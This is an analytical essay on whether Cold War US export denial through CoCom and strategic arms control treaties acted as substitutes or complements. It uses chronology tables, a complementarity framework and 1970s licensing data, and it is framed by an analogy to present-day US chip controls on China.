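# Cold War export denial and strategic arms control: substitutes or complements?

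## What were the two policies, and when did they overlap?

For most of the Cold War the United States practised export denial against the Soviet Union, withholding goods and technology to slow Soviet military progress. From 1972 it also practised strategic arms control, signing treaties with Moscow that limited long-range nuclear weapons and the defences against them. The term also covers the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In a common account, Washington began by denying technology to its rival and later turned to limits that bound both sides.

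The order matters now because the United States faces a similar pair of choices with China over compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Chip controls are US and allied restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, remote use of those chips, and the machines that make them. A compute limit would be an agreed ceiling on the compute that a country, company or training run may use. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (Free Press Journal) reports that Washington tightened its chip controls in November 2026, shortly before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two leaders then agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI.

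The account has some scholarly support on military strategy. In *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* (2019), the arms control specialist Nikolai Sokov argues that after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, both superpowers stopped seeking an early victory and began to plan for a long coexistence. Arms control grew out of that change. But Sokov describes it as a way to regulate the competition and make it safer, not to end it. A government can accept such limits and still try to stay ahead, so the change in strategy does not by itself imply that export denial stopped.

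### How CoCom worked

American export denial rested on the Export Control Act of 1949, which gave the president wide authority to decide which exports needed a licence. American controls alone could not achieve much, because the recovering economies of Western Europe were becoming sources of the same technology. President Truman therefore sent Averell Harriman to Europe to enlist the allies, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. This led to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to communist states.

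CoCom's beginnings are obscure. The fullest early description is in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The office doubted that the members ever put their understanding in writing. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, say there was no treaty because some governments wanted to play down their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc. The members completed the framework in November 1949, and CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven countries: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. By 1989 there were 17 members.

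American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, which provided for cutting off aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to the bloc. No president ever cut off aid under the act, and by 1955 the trade had grown larger than the aid, but the members stayed in the group. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials in Bonn and Paris in the late 1970s, it heard many complaints about American delays but also broad agreement that the committee was useful.

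A military decision kept export denial in place longer than the early emergency alone might have. In the early 1950s the NATO countries concluded that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons, and in December 1952 they decided to put quality ahead of quantity. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this decision locked the alliance into denial, because a technological lead loses its value once the opponent acquires the same technology. CoCom was almost three years old by then, so their argument better explains why CoCom lasted than why it began.

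The members worked from three lists. A munitions list covered all military items, and an atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Neither caused much argument. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which covered goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items), such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. This list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell items in one part without special permission, to sell those in another only up to a set quantity, and to sell those in the third only if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale. The members reviewed the lists every few years and sharply shortened the embargo list after the Korean War.

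The special permission, called an exception, covered a single sale of an item on the embargo list. Firms applied to their own governments, which passed the requests to the committee in Paris, where the members' representatives met each week to consider them. Each government looked at the technical specifications, the buyer, the intended use and whether the buyer could get the item outside CoCom. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, though the period could be extended and the United States often overran it.

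Every decision on the embargo had to be unanimous. *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper by the Washington consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors for the National Academy of Sciences, points out that any one country could object to an exception. The United States could therefore block an ally's sale of an embargoed item, but it could not add an item to the embargo if any ally objected.

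CoCom's rules had no legal force because it rested on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and only national laws could punish a firm that broke them. A member could invoke its national interest and go ahead with an export the committee had refused, although one State Department official put the number of such cases at about 12 in 30 years. Governments more often kept an awkward case away from the committee and settled it at a higher level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China. Some firms cheated, including Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that CoCom prohibited.

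The United States went further than CoCom required. It had the longest and strictest national list of any member, and it controlled many items alone, especially those of which it was virtually the only supplier. From 1962 its law had the much broader aim of controlling exports that could add to a hostile country's economic as well as military potential. American controls also covered resale abroad. A French firm that had bought an American product under licence needed a new licence from Washington to resell it to the Soviet Union. Export denial thus had a national layer and an allied one, and Washington could change the national layer without its allies' agreement.

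### What the treaties limited

American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The first round, SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, barred both countries from starting new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles after 1 July 1972, according to *1972 SALT I* (1972). It also capped the launch tubes for missiles on submarines. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, this left the United States with 1,054 silos and a ceiling of 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union with 1,618 silos and a ceiling of 950 tubes. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads.

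The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to 200 interceptors against strategic missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to 100. The treaty allowed research on missile defence to continue.

SALT II, signed in 1979, would have set the same ceiling for both countries on delivery vehicles, meaning missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers combined. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website, gives the initial ceiling of 2,400, while the Arms Control Association gives the later ceiling of 2,250. The treaty never entered into force, although both governments pledged to respect its terms.

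The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side verified compliance on the other's territory.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 was the first to require cuts in strategic weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules, and required inspections and a data exchange every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

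All five agreements applied to finished weapons and their launchers, not to the computers, machine tools or jet engines on CoCom's industrial list.

### Both tracks, 1949 to 1996

Some of the dates below vary between sources because the sources refer to different stages. CoCom's founding is given as 1949 or 1950, depending on whether the writer means the agreement or the start of work. The history published by its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates the agreement to establish the Arrangement to December 1995 and the start of its control lists to November 1996, while a British minister, in Hansard (1996), dated the formal launch to 11–12 July 1996.

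| Date | Export denial | Strategic arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Congress passes the Export Control Act; in November the allies complete CoCom's framework | None |
| 1 January 1950 | CoCom begins work | None |
| 1950–1951 | The Korean War begins; Congress passes the Battle Act | None |
| 1954 | Members shorten the embargo list | None |
| 1957 | Members end the stricter controls on China that they had adopted during the Korean War | None |
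| 1969 | The Export Administration Act replaces the 1949 Act and gives more weight to trade | SALT begins in November |
| 26 May 1972 | CoCom in operation | Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev sign the Interim Agreement and the ABM Treaty |
| 3 October 1972 | CoCom in operation | Both agreements enter into force |
| 1974 | Congress makes normal trade status for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration | A protocol halves the number of interceptors under the ABM Treaty |
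| 3 October 1977 | CoCom in operation | The Interim Agreement expires |
| 1979 | Congress passes a new Export Administration Act and repeals the Battle Act | 18 June: Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II |
| 1980 | Carter halts technology licences for the Soviet Union; CoCom adopts a policy of "no exceptions" for Soviet buyers | 3 January: Carter asks the Senate to delay SALT II |
| May 1986 | "No exceptions" continues | Ronald Reagan drops the commitment to SALT II's limits |
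| 8 December 1987 | "No exceptions" continues | Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| 1 June 1988 | "No exceptions" continues | The INF Treaty enters into force |
| 1989–1990 | After Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, CoCom resumes exceptions for the Soviet Union | The destruction of INF missiles continues |
| 1991 | CoCom in operation | 1 June: both sides complete the INF reductions; 31 July: George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev sign START I |
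| 16 November 1993 | The 17 members agree to end CoCom | START I awaits entry into force |
| 31 March 1994 | CoCom ends; former members keep using its lists nationally | The ABM and INF treaties remain in force |
| 5 December 1994 | Former members still use CoCom's lists | START I enters into force |
| 19 December 1995 | Governments agree to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement | ABM, INF and START I in force |
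| 11–12 July 1996 | 33 states launch the Wassenaar Arrangement | ABM, INF and START I in force |

The common account, in which arms limits replaced export denial, is wrong about the chronology. CoCom kept operating for almost 22 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first arms agreements, about half of its existence. In the late 1970s, French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was a relic of the Cold War and "against the spirit of detente". They would have had no reason to complain if limits had replaced denial.

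The overlap was uneven, however. Between October 1977 and June 1988, the ABM Treaty was the only one of the five agreements in force. Limits on offensive weapons in those years depended on political pledges, and during the last two years the United States had withdrawn its pledge. Counting the whole period from 1972 as one of full arms control alongside full denial therefore overstates the overlap.

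The breakup of the Soviet Union delayed START I, which took effect eight months after CoCom closed. Four of the successor states had strategic nuclear weapons on their soil, and all four had to become parties. CoCom's members closed it because the Cold War was over and controls aimed at the East no longer made sense to them. The order of events at the end of the table therefore doesn't support the common account. Russia itself was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which the Arms Control Association describes as voluntary and aimed at no particular bloc, with no veto for its members. Export denial ended in 1994 because the rival it targeted had disappeared, and by then the arms control treaties had been in place for two decades.

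Overlap alone does not show how the policies affected each other. Both policies hardened against Moscow in 1980, but the invasion of Afghanistan accounts for both changes. The White House (1980) cited the invasion as its reason for delaying SALT II, and the invasion also led Carter to stop the technology licences. The policies diverged in December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a major treaty while CoCom was still refusing all exceptions for Soviet buyers. The denial may have helped to bring about that treaty, made it harder to reach, or had no effect on it, and the dates are consistent with all three.

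## What would make two such policies substitutes or complements?

Two policies are complements if each is worth more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each is worth less. If neither changes the value of the other, they are independent. Under this definition a government can sensibly use two substitutes at once, although in everyday speech a substitute is something people use instead of something else.

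### The definition

*Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994), an essay on Japanese business, calls activities complements if doing more of some raises the returns to doing more of the others. This definition, which comes from economics, is broad enough to cover government policies. *Testing for Complementarity* (Perry, Moschini and Hennessy, 2016) gives the version for two yes-or-no choices, which suits a government deciding whether to practise export denial and whether to sign arms control treaties.

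Let V stand for the value to the United States of a combination of policies, after subtracting costs such as lost trade, friction with allies and limits on American weapons. The two policies are complements if

V(both) + V(neither) > V(denial only) + V(arms control only)

They are substitutes if the left side is smaller, and independent if the two sides are equal. Moving two terms across gives a more intuitive version:

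V(both) − V(arms control only) > V(denial only) − V(neither)

The left side is now what denial adds when treaties are in place, and the right side is what it adds when there are none. Swapping the two policies gives the same inequality, so the relation is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out. Denial therefore can't have made treaties more valuable overall while treaties made denial less valuable. Both effects may have existed, but once V counts everything, the net effect is the same in both directions.

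Suppose, to use invented numbers, that having neither policy is worth 0, denial alone is worth 3 and arms control alone is worth 4. Whether the two policies are substitutes or complements then depends on the value of having both.

| Value of both | What denial adds to arms control | What arms control adds to denial | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | Complements |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Independent |
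| 5 | 1 | 2 | Substitutes, but worth running together |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | Substitutes, and the government should drop denial |

If both together are worth 5, the policies are substitutes, because 5 is less than the 3 + 4 they are worth separately. A government would still run both, because 5 is more than the 4 it would get from arms control alone. So the 22 years in which CoCom and the treaties coexisted rule out only the last row, and even that holds only if Washington judged its own interests well.

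Scholars sometimes infer that policies are complements because states use them together. Kimball's *Explaining the Relationship between Foreign Policy Substitution & the Distributional Dilemma* (2009) starts from the political scientist David Baldwin's premise that leaders treat their foreign policy tools as complements. Kimball finds the premise reasonable because states almost never rely on their own arms without also cooperating with others. But states would also combine arms and alliances if the two were imperfect substitutes, as in the third row.

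Milgrom and Roberts describe an extreme case of complements, in which two changes each do harm alone but do good together. The United States practised export denial for two decades before it signed any treaty with Moscow limiting strategic weapons, so it evidently thought denial was worthwhile on its own. If the two policies were complements, they were a milder case than this.

### Three channels

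One policy can change the value of the other in at least three ways: by affecting security, the rival's willingness to sign an arms control agreement, and political support at home and among allies.

An arms control treaty could raise or lower the security value of export denial, perhaps depending on the type of treaty. The 1972 Interim Agreement capped missile launchers but not the quality of the missiles. Under such a cap, better guidance becomes a more important way for a rival to gain an advantage, so withholding the technology behind it is worth more. A treaty that abolishes a whole class of missile makes it less valuable to withhold technology useful mainly for that class, since there are no longer any such missiles to improve.

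The rival's willingness to sign matters because Washington could impose an embargo without Moscow's consent but could not make a treaty without it. *The Strategic Sources of Foreign Policy Substitution* (Clark and Reed 2005) argues that the strategic behaviour of other states limits the policies reasonably available to a leader. The paper is about leaders in trouble at home, but the point applies more strongly to a treaty, which the other state can refuse.

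Using the earlier numbers, suppose a signed treaty is worth 8 and Moscow has a 50% chance of signing without denial, so seeking a treaty is worth 4. Denial is worth 3 whether or not Moscow signs, so the two policies' separate values add up to 7. If denial raises the chance of a signature to 75%, the policies together are worth 3 + 6 = 9, and they are complements. If denial lowers the chance to 25%, they are worth 3 + 2 = 5, and they are substitutes. In this example, neither policy changes the other's military usefulness, and the result comes entirely from Moscow's response.

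Export denial could make Moscow either more or less willing to limit arms. A government that is falling behind in technology may want limits before the gap widens. Or it may keep large numbers of weapons to make up for their poorer quality, or take the embargo as a sign that the other side still hopes to win. Washington might also offer to relax denial in exchange for a treaty. Denial would then help to produce the treaty, but only because Washington gave some of it up. Since controls would loosen as the talks advanced, the two policies would look like substitutes to an outside observer.

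Political support is the remaining channel. Palmer and Morgan (2006), in *A Theory of Foreign Policy*, argue that American power after 1945 allowed a single foreign policy to satisfy both those who wanted to contain the Soviet Union and those who wanted openings for American business. That consensus broke up as the country's relative power declined. After Vietnam, Americans argued over whether to keep focusing on opposing the Soviet Union or to seek more economic and social coordination with other countries. Amid this disagreement, a president might keep export controls tight to win over senators who distrusted a treaty, which would make the policies complements. But a treaty could also make it harder to persuade an ally to turn down a sale, as the French complaints about CoCom and détente suggest, which would make the policies substitutes.

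If the three effects add up, their contributions to the inequality do too. A gain of 2 through security and a loss of 3 through Moscow's response, with no political effect, would make the policies substitutes overall. Solid evidence on one effect therefore cannot show whether the policies are substitutes or complements without some idea of how large the other two are.

### Research on foreign policy substitutability

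Political scientists study a related idea, foreign policy substitutability, which holds that a government can pursue one goal by different means. According to Kimball, most scholars credit Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr with pioneering this research in 1989. They warned against studying one policy at a time. A threatened government may build weapons, find an ally or negotiate, and a study that counts only weapons will record no response from a government that found an ally instead.

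Palmer and Morgan's "two-good" theory assumes that states want two things from foreign policy: change in the parts of the world they dislike and maintenance of the parts they like. To predict how more effort on one policy will affect another, one has to know which of these goods each policy produces and why the government increased its effort. Palmer and Morgan consider the traditional view, that more resources for one policy mean fewer for all the others, too simple.

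Morgan and Palmer (2000), in *A Model of Foreign Policy Substitutability*, derive three predictions from a model of this kind. A state that becomes more powerful should put more resources into all its policies. When one policy becomes more efficient, the state should put less into the others. And when one good becomes more important to the state, it should shift resources to policies that produce that good from policies that produce other goods.

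Export denial looks like maintenance because it protected an American technological lead. The 1972 limits on launchers also look like maintenance, while the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, is closer to change. If denial and the 1972 limits served the same good, the model implies that the two policies could move in opposite directions in one year and together in another, depending on the cause. Better satellites made treaties easier to check and therefore more efficient, which should have led Washington to put more into treaties and less into denial. A new Soviet threat to the status quo should have led it to put more into both.

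The theory does not fit 1980 well. The invasion of Afghanistan presumably led Washington to place more value on maintenance, and Carter did tighten denial, but he also shelved SALT II. Palmer and Morgan assume that domestic political arrangements have very little effect on foreign policy, but Carter needed the Senate's consent. A treaty also needs the rival's consent, which a government cannot get just by allocating more resources.

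The tests of the theory concern other policies. Morgan and Palmer examined how greater resources, new alliances and more efficient existing alliances affected how often states started conflicts and how much they increased military spending. The results did not fit the traditional version, but a model with several goods could explain them. *Give or take* (Palmer, Wohlander and Morgan 2002) studied foreign aid from 21 states between 1966 and 1992 and found that the amount depended on the rest of a state's foreign policy. Palmer and Morgan's book reports further support and some failed predictions.

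Scholars have written more about whether alliances substitute for a country's own arms, but their findings conflict. Diehl (1994), in *Substitutes or Complements*, studied rivalries between major powers, the setting closest to the Cold War, and later reviews list the article among those that found the two to be complements. DiGiuseppe and Poast (2016), in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, think the results conflict because earlier studies ignored the ally's type of government. Using data from 1950 to 2001, they found that states with democratic allies spent less on their militaries, but they found no such association for alliances with non-democracies. They attribute this to democracies being more reliable allies, since a state that fears abandonment keeps its own arms as insurance.

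DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, found something similar among American allies between 1960 and 2010. Having an alliance with the United States did not by itself make much difference to military spending. Spending was lower where Washington also sent signals of support, such as troop deployments and public statements.

None of this research tests export denial or arms control treaties, but the finding about reliability suggests a hypothesis. If Washington kept denying technology partly as insurance against a treaty's collapse, denial should have been worth less under a treaty it trusted. Verification, which lets each party check that the other is keeping an agreement, would then make the two policies more like substitutes.

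The analogy has limits. Most of these studies measure a trade-off within a government's budget, which hardly applies to export denial because it costs a treasury little; exporters and allies bear the main costs. The studies also average over many countries. Clark, Nordstrom and Reed (2008), in *Substitution Is in the Variance*, found that states with abundant resources have more discretion and behave less uniformly than poor ones, so the average is an especially poor guide to a country as rich as the United States.

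### The common-cause problem

Checking whether the two Cold War policies rose and fell together can mislead, because a third factor may have influenced both. Perry and colleagues faced this problem when they studied why farmers who planted soybeans engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate also tended to plough less. The seeds may have made it more profitable to plough less, or better-educated farmers may have been more likely to do both. In the second case, the two practices would occur together even if neither affected the other.

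*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) shows that hidden common causes of this kind can bias the usual tests for complementarity. It also shows that several tests can be biased in the same direction, so agreement among them is not very reassuring.

In the Cold War, the most likely common cause is the state of relations between Washington and Moscow. Better relations make treaties easier to reach and denial seem less necessary, and worse relations do the reverse. The two policies would then move in opposite directions and look like substitutes even if they were independent. This bias is the opposite of the one for the soybean farmers, whose education could make their two practices look more complementary than they were.

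Détente could also hide complementarity. Milgrom and Roberts show that complements tend to rise and fall together when circumstances change, but only if the change doesn't favour one while working against the other. A thaw in relations favours arms control and works against export denial.

Research on arms and allies has the opposite problem. DiGiuseppe and Poast suggest that a state in serious danger, as France may have been when it allied with Russia in the 1890s, will seek both arms and allies. A researcher who overlooked the danger could conclude that the alliance had made the arms more valuable.

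Perry and colleagues worked around the problem using data on the choices of 29,518 soybean growers between 1998 and 2011. Their model covered all four combinations of seed and tillage and included factors that directly affected only one of the two choices. They could follow some farmers over time, since on average 43% of those in one year's sample reappeared in the next. They also used a few early cases in which a district seemed to have no access to the new seeds. They concluded that the practices were complements, and that the seeds had raised the use of reduced tillage by about 10%.

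The Cold War evidence covers one rivalry and five agreements. Only two of the four combinations in the inequality occurred between 1950 and 1994: denial alone until 1972, and both policies after that. The United States never tried treaties without denial against the Soviet Union. The nearest equivalent came after CoCom closed, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. CoCom's weekly decisions provide many more observations of denial, but arms control changed only a few times across all of them.

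Weaker versions of the same methods are still possible. When a firm outside CoCom begins to sell a machine that CoCom restricts, denying that machine achieves less, but the case for a missile treaty is unchanged. If American arms control policy still shifts in response, the two policies are probably connected. Comparing controls on individual products can also help, because a general thaw should loosen them on most goods, including those with little bearing on missiles, while a treaty that substitutes for denial should loosen them mainly on goods useful for the weapons it limits.

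### What each hypothesis predicts

Because there were so few treaties, most of the useful evidence will come from records of how officials and negotiators reasoned, and from licensing decisions made around the time of particular agreements. The three hypotheses make different predictions about each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Complements | Substitutes | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Officials argue that denial will help to secure a treaty, or that a treaty makes denial more worthwhile | Officials argue that a treaty lets them relax denial, or that denial will cost them a treaty | Officials decide each policy on its own merits and rarely mention the other |
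| Licensing data | After a treaty, refusals rise for goods related to the limited weapons, compared with other goods | After a treaty, approvals rise for those goods, compared with other goods | Approvals follow changes in technology and foreign supply, and treaties make no difference |
| Negotiations | Moscow makes concessions because it fears falling further behind | Moscow stalls after new controls, or refuses to sign until Washington lifts old ones | New controls do not change Moscow's positions |

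The most valuable document would be an internal paper in which officials estimated the value of export denial both with and without a treaty. Comparing the two estimates would come close to measuring directly whether a treaty raised or lowered the value of denial. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a president trying to get a treaty through the Senate has a reason to say that it goes well with firm export controls, whatever officials conclude internally.

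Soviet requests for looser export controls show that Moscow disliked denial, but negotiators often ask for things they don't insist on. What Moscow did next is better evidence. If it signed an arms agreement even though its request had been refused, denial was at least not a decisive obstacle. If it made a military concession in return for looser controls, denial had value in bargaining.

The hypothesis that the two policies were independent is the hardest to confirm, because it mostly predicts that researchers will find no link between them. They could also find no link because records are missing, especially where files remain classified. The best evidence for independence would be cases where a link could easily have appeared but did not, such as a meeting where the same officials discussed a pending treaty and a disputed computer sale and treated them as separate matters.

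Episodes that run against the general state of relations are also especially informative. For example, the INF Treaty was signed while CoCom's "no exceptions" policy was in force, although improving relations alone should have loosened controls. But a single episode may have its own causes, and in this case the continued presence of Soviet troops in Afghanistan may have kept the policy in place.

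## Did export controls loosen as arms control advanced in the 1970s?

CoCom's members granted many more exceptions to the embargo in the 1970s, but they hardly shortened the embargo list. Most of the real growth in the value of exceptions came by the end of 1972, and from 1976 the committee approved a smaller share of the requests it received. This fits poorly with the usual description of the decade, found in Marks's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, as a steady relaxation that ended abruptly when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

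### The embargo list

CoCom kept its list secret, so two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, estimated its length from published national lists, private interviews and other sources. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reproduces their figures. The table omits June 1964 because the printed figure, 1,507, is an obvious misprint.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
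|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| September 1969 | 156 |
| September 1972 | 151 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The members cut the list by 59% between January 1952 and July 1958, more than a decade before SALT began. The fighting in Korea had stopped, and the European members wanted a narrower definition of strategic goods so that they could trade more with the East. Between September 1969, two months before the talks opened, and March 1976, the list shrank by seven items, or less than 5%. It was still longer than in July 1958.

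The members could have used the 1974–75 review to cut the list if they thought the 1972 agreements had made the embargo less necessary. They left it two items shorter than in September 1972. In 1978 the Carter administration told Congress that reviews now seldom produced dramatic changes and mostly involved updating technical descriptions.

### The growth of exceptions

The list stayed much the same, but the members made more use of exceptions. The figures below cover sales to all communist countries. The right-hand column adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices.

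| Year | Approved exceptions, current dollars (millions) | In 1967 dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 11 | 11 |
| 1968 | 8 | 8 |
| 1969 | 19 | 17 |
| 1970 | 62 | 53 |
| 1971 | 56 | 46 |
| 1972 | 124 | 99 |
| 1973 | 106 | 80 |
| 1974 | 119 | 81 |
| 1975 | 185 | 115 |
| 1976 | 162 | 95 |
| 1977 | 214 | 118 |

The value of exceptions rose more than nineteenfold in current dollars, from $11 million to $214 million, and about elevenfold after inflation. Roughly three-quarters of the real increase came between 1969 and 1972, while American and Soviet negotiators were working on SALT I. Over the next five years the value grew by only about a fifth. If signing the treaties had itself persuaded governments to relax the embargo, the larger rise should have come afterwards, unless they were already relaxing it because they expected a treaty.

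The committee approved an average of about 510 exceptions a year from 1971 to 1973, then 1,243 in 1974 and 1,646 in 1975. The number fell by almost half in 1976. The average value of an exception more than doubled between 1975 and 1977, from about $112,000 to about $256,000, so the total value could rise while the number of approvals fell.

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | Share approved |
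|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 90% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 92% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 84% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 77% |

Another OTA table gives 886 approvals for 1977, but only 836 is consistent with the year's total. The difference is too small to affect the trend.

The committee refused very few requests outright, but refusals rose from about 1% of requests in 1974 and 1975 to about 3% in the next two years, and more cases remained undecided. The United States was responsible for much of this strictness, objecting in 30 of the 31 cases that failed in 1977. It also made about two-fifths of all requests between 1974 and 1977, more than any other country, and the committee refused none of them.

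OTA attributes the large number of American requests partly to the American lead in computers, which needed exceptions more often than most goods. It says computers made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, but its dollar figures ($168 million of $214 million) imply 79%. Its 1974 figure for computers ($120 million) is also higher than its figure for all exceptions that year ($119 million), so the two tables were evidently compiled differently. Either way, computers made up well over half of the value in 1977.

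### Why these figures are imperfect measures

An item count gives a single instrument the same weight as a whole class of machines, and it misses changes in wording. *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a study by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes one such change that was under discussion in Washington in 1972. The change would have redefined the CoCom entry for numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, so that some of them escaped the embargo even though the number of items on the list stayed the same.

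A long list can also omit an important new technology. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed the sale of five seismic systems to the Soviet Union for oil exploration. The systems contained array processors, fast computing devices that navies could also use to track submarines. GAO found that no official who reviewed the sale had noticed this use. Array processors did not get their own entry on the American control list until more than ten years after they were developed.

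The dollar value of exceptions depended on what communist countries wanted to buy and could afford, as well as on the rules. In 1972, exports from NATO countries to communist ones grew twice as fast as their sales in other overseas markets. Exceptions would probably have grown amid that growth in trade even if the committee had applied the same standards. Technical progress may also have increased the number of requests, because each new generation of ordinary commercial computers was more likely to exceed limits the members had set years earlier.

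Price is a poor guide to military importance too. In a March 1972 memorandum to President Nixon, *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe*, the interagency official Nathaniel Samuels reported that the Commerce Department had refused to license $200,000 worth of American equipment for testing integrated circuits in Romania. The equipment was worth far less than a large computer, but it would have supported a whole production line. France had set up that line as part of a project to help Romania make its own computers, and had refused to submit the project to CoCom. The committee's statistics therefore omit a transfer that mattered more than most of those they include.

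Refusal rates are similarly incomplete, since firms may withdraw requests they expect to fail. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million the committee approved.

None of these series separates goods useful for strategic missiles from other goods, or Soviet buyers from Polish or Chinese ones. This is their most serious shortcoming for the question of substitutes and complements, because we cannot tell from them whether SALT changed export controls on the technology behind the weapons it limited.

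### Three decisions in 1972

Records of individual decisions are better evidence of motive. GAO studied eight licensing cases at the request of Senator Jake Garn, but critics had already singled these cases out, so they are not typical. Some of the files were ten years old, and many of the officials involved were unavailable or remembered little.

One case concerned grinding machines for making precision ball bearings. In 1961 the Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines because the bearings went into both military and civilian goods. When the question came up again in 1972, an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusal, even though the officials knew that several foreign firms made comparable machines and that recent attempts to control them through CoCom had failed. The White House received the recommendation just before Nixon went to Moscow in May to sign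 the first arms agreements, and never adopted it.

After Nixon's return, officials reopened the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could get the machines elsewhere. GAO points out that this contradicted Nixon's own stated policy, which ruled out that argument when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The Commerce Department sent a technician to a Swiss factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department then dropped its objection without considering whether the United States could persuade the Swiss to stop selling. The committee reversed its recommendation with little discussion, and the Commerce Department issued the licences four months after the unanimous vote against them. Everyone who reviewed the case knew that the machines would probably ease Soviet shortages of bearings for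 military use, but that does not establish whether they improved Soviet missiles.

The same year, the Commerce Department licensed five milling machines for the Kama River truck plant, a large Soviet factory that Western companies were helping to build. Three were numerically controlled and were the first CoCom-embargoed items that Washington had licensed for the project. Officials concluded that European firms could supply similar machines, relying on the applicant's information and a technical review rather than visits to those firms. Nixon had already decided that American companies could take part in the project, but the officials were unsure whether he meant to include embargoed machine tools. They recommended approval anyway and told the White House about the uncertainty.

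The third decision, on Poland, is much better documented. National security adviser Kissinger (1971) told Nixon in *French Proposal to Manufacture Integrated Circuits in Poland* that France had been asking since June 1970 for permission to help Poland make integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip. Nixon refused. Britain then proposed a similar sale, and its officials said there was political interest in it at the highest level of their government, according to the National Security Council's *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe* (1972).

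Samuels told Nixon that integrated circuits were a significant reason for the superior quality of American strategic weapons. He said the Soviet bloc could make them only in laboratories and pilot plants and was at least five years behind in mass production, but that the British and French equipment would allow Poland to mass-produce them. Britain and France replied that Poland would manage this within several years anyway, and that a refusal would push it into closer cooperation with Moscow.

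Either decision could weaken CoCom. If Washington refused, France might ignore the committee, as it had before, and Britain hinted that it might issue a licence in defiance of the rules. If Washington gave way, smaller members might demand concessions of their own. The State Department favoured approval with conditions, while the Commerce and Defense Departments favoured refusal. Commerce suggested a compromise in which the allies would sell finished circuits for civilian use more freely but withhold the means of making them.

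Nixon withdrew the American objection on 29 March 1972. In *Letter From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1972) told the French foreign minister that the finished circuits must be used only for peaceful purposes, and asked France to keep denying the manufacturing technology to other communist countries. Britain's prime minister, Edward Heath, replied that a Polish promise not to re-export the circuits would be hard to get. In *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath*, Nixon (1972) politely referred the matter to CoCom, although one of Kissinger's aides had wanted the reply to convey American irritation at British pressure.

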